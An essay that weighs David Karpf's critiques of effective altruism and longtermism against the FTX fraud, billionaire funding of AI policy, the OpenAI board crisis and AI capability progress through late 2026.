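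These replies are right about the doctrine, but Bankman-Fried seems to have known it and rejected it. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at his trial that he called himself a utilitarian and thought the usual utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing did not work. Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, but she had little reason to invent this part of her testimony, because they did not need evidence of his ethical views to prove that he took the money.

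Her testimony is the best evidence that philosophy played some part, but it points more to utilitarianism than to effective altruism, and hardly at all to longtermism. Bankman-Fried's parents, both Stanford professors, were self-declared utilitarians, as Prospect notes in its review of Lewis. Morris, who is very hostile to the movement, writes in *"Earn to Give" and the Ethics of Mediocrity* that Bankman-Fried absorbed these ideas from long conversations with his mother before he met MacAskill. A reviewer in Lawfare doubted that the philosophy was the main influence on him.

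Karpf's portrait gives another reason for doubt. Maximising expected value requires at least keeping track of what one has, but Karpf describes someone who was playing a video game instead. The recklessness may have come first, with the philosophy added later to make it sound better.

### A good name

Morris argues that effective altruism offered Bankman-Fried both "material power and moral authority". On this account, the movement made him look like the last person who would steal, and it did not need to persuade him to do it.

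In *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, Mounk calls Sam Bankman-Fried "a fraud twice over" because he misappropriated his customers' cash and spent enormous sums on himself while professing modesty. Many of the movement's intellectual leaders were his close friends, and most of its core institutions had come to rely on his money. Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) discloses that the section that published it had also won a $200,000 grant from his family's foundation that August. Vox retained editorial control and paused the grant-funded project after the collapse.

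A few days after the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried exchanged messages with Piper, the journalist who had reviewed MacAskill's book, and agreed that his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. It is hard to know whether he was being sincere, because he was a gifted liar and had just lost everything. He may have both believed in the cause and used it.

Of the three explanations, this one fits best with what Karpf had written before the collapse. He had warned that longtermism gave rich people moral cover, and his ConstitutionDAO post shows how good publicity can be turned into money. But he did not combine these two points into an account of FTX. Moral cover could help with both neglect and fraud, but his August warning was about neglect, so Bankman-Fried's theft from his customers does not confirm it.

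It is also unclear how much FTX gained from the good name. The name helped Bankman-Fried recruit, since many of Alameda's first employees were effective altruists, and it won him friendly profiles. Customers had more ordinary reasons to use FTX, since cryptocurrency prices were rising and the exchange was large and easy to trade on.

### An ordinary cryptocurrency fraud

Karpf writes about those ordinary reasons. Lewis thought FTX had been a wonderful business because it collected fees on so many trades. Karpf asks how many of those trades were wash trades, in which the same party buys and sells to make a market look busy, and how many depended on Alameda. He compares Lewis to someone who admits that tulips may be overvalued but insists that the tulip market must be sound because there is so much trading. Alameda was also FTX's market maker, the firm that stands ready to buy and sell. When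 prices fell, Alameda owed more than it could pay.

This account explains the collapse without relying on philosophy. FTX was only one of several cryptocurrency failures that year. Karpf lists the Terra and Luna coins, the lender Celsius and the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital, none of which had a moral philosopher advising its charity. The founders of Terra and Celsius later pleaded guilty to fraud. If several cryptocurrency bosses had similar downfalls and only one was an effective altruist, the industry explains those downfalls better than effective altruism does.

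Karpf's review therefore comes closest to the view that the philosophy had little to do with the fraud, but he never states that view. He was reviewing three books about cryptocurrency, and he may have thought cryptocurrency was the more important subject. He returned to gambling in September 2024, when he reviewed Silver's *On the Edge*, a book that deals at length with Bankman-Fried, for Foreign Policy. In his newsletter post about that review, *What Nate Silver gets wrong about risk*, he complains that Silver celebrates successful gamblers and ignores the risks they create for everyone else. That is a good objection to betting other people's deposits, but the post does not mention FTX either.

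The comparison with Celsius and Terra shows that cryptocurrency could produce a fraud without effective altruism, but not that Bankman-Fried would have started an exchange, or run it the same way, if he had never heard of earning to give. MacAskill's advice in 2012 helped lead Bankman-Fried to want a fortune. Most likely, the industry made the theft easy, the movement made people slow to suspect it, and his own version of utilitarianism removed an objection that would have stopped someone else.

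### Longtermism's truth and its institutions

Even if that is right and the philosophy carries some of the blame, it would not follow that longtermism is false. Whether people born in a thousand years matter does not depend on how one of their advocates treated his customers. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit allowed that people who try to follow a moral theory may bring about worse results by that theory's own standard, but he argued that this would not refute the theory. It would be a reason to follow other rules in daily life, which is roughly what Chappell recommends.

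The double-or-nothing game raises a harder problem for the theory. Greaves and MacAskill's argument for strong longtermism also relies on multiplying probabilities by values. If the stake is the whole world, someone who always maximises expected value should play all ten rounds, which gives a 99.88% chance of causing human extinction. It would be odd for people who consider extinction the worst outcome to accept that. A longtermist who refuses to play needs a principle that limits the use of expected value, and must then check whether the argument for putting the far future first still works under that principle. Donating to pandemic prevention is much less troubling, since the worst likely result is a wasted donation. Philosophers knew about this puzzle long before FTX, and the bankruptcy added no evidence on either side.

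The collapse counts slightly against longtermists' confidence in their own foresight. MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried for ten years and did not see the fraud coming. The movement tries to estimate the risk of extinction over the next century, but it misjudged the risk to its own funding. Professional investors made the same mistake, as did Lewis, who had extraordinary access, and detecting fraud takes different skills from assessing the danger of a virus. Still, the episode is a reason to be wary when the same small group both estimates the risks and receives the money for reducing them.

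The evidence against the institutions is much stronger. Vox blamed an immature culture and argued that effective altruism needed stronger guardrails but did not have to give up its ideas. The Future Fund's grants show that guardrails were missing. MacAskill advised the fund while it paid his own organisations, which he should not have done even if every dollar had been honestly earned.

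## Billionaires, AI forecasts and AI policy, 2022 to 2026

In an essay of August 2022, Karpf accused two billionaires, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, of using longtermists as "intellectual cover". The essay does not mention Bankman-Fried. Karpf also thought longtermism depended on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he said was "nowhere close" and might never come. His claim about intellectual cover has held up in part, but his AGI forecast has mostly failed.

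### Musk and Thiel

Karpf reasoned that complaints about a businessman's decisions look petty when a philosophy treats those decisions as historic. By that logic, if great men are spreading consciousness through the cosmos, it hardly matters whether Tesla mistreats its factory workers or Palantir lies about what its software can predict. He did not quote either man or cite a case of one of them answering a complaint this way.

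That August, Musk recommended MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* on Twitter as "a close match for my philosophy". He had already wanted to settle Mars for about twenty years, so he did not get the idea from MacAskill. But an Oxford philosopher could make the idea more respectable, which is roughly what Karpf meant by cover.

Thiel fits the claim badly, because he publicly attacks the people he is supposed to be hiding behind. He helped to fund early research on AI safety, but later turned against people who worry about existential risk. According to the Washington Post, he said in lectures in San Francisco in 2025 that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wants to stop science. One of his examples was Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone.

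### Two kinds of AI ethics

Karpf's doubts about AGI led him to divide AI ethics into two kinds. He thought one kind took for granted that world-changing breakthroughs were close and then considered the ethics of a perfect AGI. He called this critihype, a word he borrowed from Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, who uses it for criticism that accepts promoters' claims about what a technology can do.

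The other kind studies the systems people already use. Karpf's main example was policing. If engineers train a model on the records of racist policing, it will learn the same pattern, and officials may then treat its output as objective. He also complained about the energy used to generate images. He credited this work to Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, who described language models as "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string likely words together without understanding them.

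The distinction is useful, but critihype is an accusation of factual error. A critic who believes a promoter's claim is spreading hype only if the claim is false, so the charge against longtermists depends on Karpf's forecast being right. The case against the policing model doesn't depend on his forecast, because a biased model harms the same people whether or not anyone ever builds AGI. Karpf blurred this difference a little by adding that many of AI's problems arise because the systems fall so far short of the hype. Problems of that sort should shrink as the systems improve, but a surveillance system may do more harm as it gets better.

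He also exaggerated how much longtermism depends on AGI. None of MacAskill's three premises mentions AI, and a longtermist can work on pandemics without an opinion on AI. Even longtermists who put AI first do not need to believe that AGI is "inevitable", to use Karpf's word, because a 10% chance would be more than enough to justify that priority.

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a related complaint that applies even if AGI is possible: the promise of AGI tilts debates about what AI is doing to society now. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that a really powerful superintelligence would not find climate change particularly difficult to address. Anyone who believes him has less reason to pay for cutting emissions today. Even if he is right, delaying those cuts could do a lot of damage before such a system exists.

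### Andreessen's manifesto

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto". Karpf answered within days in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* (2023). He had read the same arguments in 1990s issues of WIRED, and he thought the results of the following thirty years counted against them. He called Andreessen's optimism "a shield", arguing that Andreessen wanted the public to judge technology's leaders by their ambitions instead of their track records.

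Karpf had made nearly the same charge against longtermism, but Andreessen opposed the longtermists. The manifesto lists the names under which, in his view, people have spread hostility to technology, starting with "existential risk". Karpf quotes seven other items from the list and leaves that one out. Andreessen also wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and that preventable deaths of this kind were a form of murder. Billionaires can evidently find flattering philosophies other than longtermism. Andreessen was using future lives to argue against present rules, just as Karpf had feared a longtermist would, but he did so to dismiss the longtermists' main worry.

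Karpf's own proposal was moderate. He pointed out that people can influence the direction of technology as well as speed it up or slow it down. A government could spend heavily on chip manufacturing and still write rules that protect copyright and patients' privacy and "evaluate (low probability) existential risk concerns". Many AI safety advocates would accept this proposal if he removed the words "low probability".

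Many of the people most worried about existential risk want governments to restrain AI companies, which is the best reply to the claim that their philosophy gives billionaires cover. Rich technologists like Andreessen oppose such restraints, so his philosophy would give a billionaire a better excuse to do as he likes than theirs would.

Karpf did not address this reply when he returned to the subject in May 2025, in an admiring review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*. He credited Becker with documenting how the work of MacAskill, Toby Ord, Yudkowsky and others both supports the tech billionaire class and receives support from it. He placed Andreessen in that class alongside Musk, Bankman-Fried, Altman and Thiel. Each of them has at some point found one of the thinkers Becker covers congenial, but grouping them together obscures a dispute over whether anyone should regulate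 AI.

### The OpenAI board

That fight had already become public at OpenAI. Its founders set it up as a non-profit, and the non-profit's board later came to oversee a subsidiary that could make a limited profit (Fortune, 2023). Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist foundation, gave OpenAI at least $30 million in its early years, according to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*. Holden Karnofsky, an executive at the foundation, sat on OpenAI's board, and when he resigned, Helen Toner, who had also worked for the foundation, took his seat. Another director, Tasha McCauley, had also worked in the effective altruism movement, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

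On 17 November 2023 Toner, McCauley and two other directors dismissed Altman. They accused him of not being candid but, as the Columbia Journalism Review points out, gave no details. Andreessen treated the dispute as one between accelerationists and doomers, and posted "E/acc!", the slogan of people who want AI developed as fast as possible.

Karpf did not want either side to win the dispute at OpenAI, and he titled his post about it *On OpenAI: Let Them Fight* (quoted at length in jmason.ie's *Links for 2023-11-21*, 2023). He wrote that OpenAI had presented itself as the responsible company in the AI race, but now looked like a group of weird internet nerds who had burned the company down over their philosophical arguments, "a mix of ridiculous ideologues and untrustworthy grifters". He thought this was probably good news, because generative AI would develop in a healthier way if people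 distrusted those building it. In January 2024, he summed up the affair as "weird-nerd-infighting" in *Silicon Valley runs on Futurity*, a post about how excitement over AI had revived technology shares.

Philosophy probably does not explain Altman's dismissal, since a director with no opinion about AGI could also dismiss a chief executive for misleading the board. But effective altruism had become a source of tension inside the company. *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, relays a Wall Street Journal report about a chat channel that included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who dismissed Altman. About two days before the dismissal, executives in the channel said that effective altruism was the real problem and that the company needed to cut its links to it.

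The episode mostly counts against Karpf's claim about cover. Effective altruist money did bring influence, but a director from that movement used hers to try to remove Altman, one of the most powerful men in the industry. He returned within a week, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

A stronger complaint, which Karpf does not make in either post, is that people who feared AI helped build two of the companies now racing to develop it. Open Philanthropy helped fund OpenAI because it was worried about AI. In 2021 several OpenAI researchers left to found a competitor, Anthropic, and Understanding AI reports a widespread belief that they thought OpenAI was taking too few precautions.

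### Money in Washington

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It paid to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank where Toner went to work. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that this network drew lawmakers' attention away from present harms and towards speculative catastrophes, and warned that the rules it favoured, such as licences for advanced AI, could protect the leading companies from competition.

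This is the best evidence for a version of Karpf's claim, one about who sets the agenda rather than whether Musk can excuse conditions in his factories. A billionaire's foundation should not pay the people who advise Congress on a new industry, even if the advice is good. But the fellows' critics have to explain why so many companies oppose the rules that supposedly help them.

For the 2026 elections, much of the industry's money went to opposing strict state laws on AI. Leading the Future, a political group with that aim, started in 2025 with over $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards, though Anthropic also sells AI and so had its own interest in the outcome.

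Some of the pressure for restraint comes from within the AI industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter a statement in which roughly 1,337 employees of the major Western AI companies asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Many of these employees presumably own shares that would be worth more if nobody slowed down.

Rich technologists were therefore funding both sides of the argument about AI policy. That supports Karpf's broader worry that a handful of them have far too much say over everyone's future, but not the idea that longtermism is the philosophy they share.

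### The firebomb

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and nobody was hurt. In *AI populism's warning shots*, the technology writer Jasmine Sun linked the attack and the campaigns against data centres to a wider revolt against AI as a project of out-of-touch billionaires. Karpf objected in *"AI Populism" is a term that obscures more than it reveals*. He wrote that the suspect appeared to have taken Yudkowsky's book on existential risk too seriously. He described the people fighting data centres as "Sierra Club-types", who write to legislators and go to zoning meetings about pollution and energy prices. Karpf, who once sat on the Sierra Club's board, was plainly on their side.

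Karpf was right to keep the two groups apart. He also accused Altman of using one attacker to discredit every critic of AI. That was a fair warning, but he then did something similar on a smaller scale when he described "Yudkowsky fans throwing molotov cocktails" as a community operating far outside normal politics. There was one suspect, and Sun reports that most AI safety intellectuals, including some of Altman's harshest critics, condemned the attack. Paying for congressional fellows and signing open letters are also normal political activities.

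Karpf says in the post that the only thing the two groups have in common is that both are a problem for the AI industry. That is hard to reconcile with his 2022 essay, where he described people who worry about AGI as the industry's cover. The later description fits the evidence better, though he does not remark on the change and still thinks Yudkowsky's circle is too fond of billionaires.

### GPT-5 and the S-curve

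Karpf's AGI scepticism lasted longer. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, and he responded with *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*. Naive AI futurism was his term for assuming that AI will keep improving as fast as it did with the latest model. He thought AI's boosters and its doomers both did this. He cited the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had predicted AGI by 2027 based on "straight lines on a graph". GPT-5 seemed to Karpf to be a modest upgrade, like a new iPhone, and he felt that progress was slowing.

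He illustrated this with two graphs. In the first, a line shoots upwards. The second zooms out to show that the line was only the start of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. In the standard version of such a curve, the growth rate is

k(1 − x/L)

where k is the initial rate, x is the present level and L is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth still runs at 99% of its initial rate. At half the ceiling it runs at 50%. Someone near the bottom therefore can't tell an S-curve from endless exponential growth, as Karpf says. But the same formula means that a person who merely knows growth must stop someday has no idea whether it will stop next year or after another thousandfold increase. The sign to look for is a lengthening doubling time.

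Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* argued at the time that people had misread the release. He thought OpenAI had botched it, but that the main GPT-5 models were the best in their classes. He was alarmed that Washington was concluding that AI would not improve much and that AGI was no longer a worry, and he suspected that people who wanted American companies to win market share were encouraging this. In *AI #162* he added that many in the White House really wanted AI progress to be stalling. Karpf had warned that belief in AGI was useful to the industry. If Mowshowitz is right, disbelief was also useful to it, because few politicians will regulate a danger they think is imaginary.

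### The record to December 2026

AI models' time horizons are doubling faster than before. METR, an independent evaluator, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models managed about an hour, and METR put the doubling time at around seven months. At that pace they would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. That month METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are largely in software, where progress has been unusually fast, but Karpf's feeling about GPT-5 was still wrong.

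On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but he says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

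This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that Claude is a stochastic parrot. Mathematicians had been looking for the proof for over 160 years, so Claude could not have copied it from anything it had read. Karpf also wrote in 2022 that winning at Go or writing convincing text had "no relationship" to building a general intelligence. That was reasonable to say about a program that only plays Go. But Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write emails and computer code, and the successors to the text-writing systems of 2022 turned out to be able to do much more than write convincing text.

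AGI has probably not arrived. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3%. Karpf could still say that AGI may never exist, but his claim that it was "nowhere close" has proved wrong, and so has his explanation of why.

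This counts in favour of the longtermists' judgement, as FTX counted against it. They treated advanced AI as a serious possibility when Karpf was calling it a thought experiment for Oxford philosophers. That does not show that AGI will be an existential threat, or that the far future outweighs the present.

Karpf's economic complaints have fared better. He wrote in August 2025 that companies were spending billions on productivity gains that failed to materialise. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman still called the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". In May 2026 Karpf compared AI to the broadband bubble and, potentially, to the housing market of 2008. The broadband comparison is more interesting because investors lost fortunes on cables that proved extremely useful, and AI shares could likewise collapse without AI being a fraud or a dead end.

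### What does not depend on the forecast

In his review of Becker, Karpf endorsed an objection to longtermism that holds even if progress is fast. Becker argues that longtermists have made up the tiny probabilities they rely on, a practice Karpf calls "toy reasoning". This is a strong objection to any argument that needs 10⁵² future people to outweigh a billion living ones.

This objection is much weaker against the case for worrying about AI, which no longer depends on huge numbers of future people. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, the expected toll among the 8 billion people alive now is 80 million. Someone who gives no weight to people born later still has ample reason to want AI companies under control. The 1% is a guess, but nobody can justify rounding it down to zero. So the progress that Karpf did not expect has also made longtermism less necessary to the case for AI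 safety.

His concern for present harms never depended on the forecast. Police can misuse a biased model today, and the neighbours of a data centre pay for its electricity however capable its models are. His concern about power has become more urgent, since control of a machine that can do most intellectual work would be worth far more than control of a disappointing one. His advice to the industry in the April 2026 post would be just as good if AGI arrived next year. He said that its real choice was between legitimate and illegitimate backlash, and that companies that shut people out of zoning boards and legislatures would get more firebombs.
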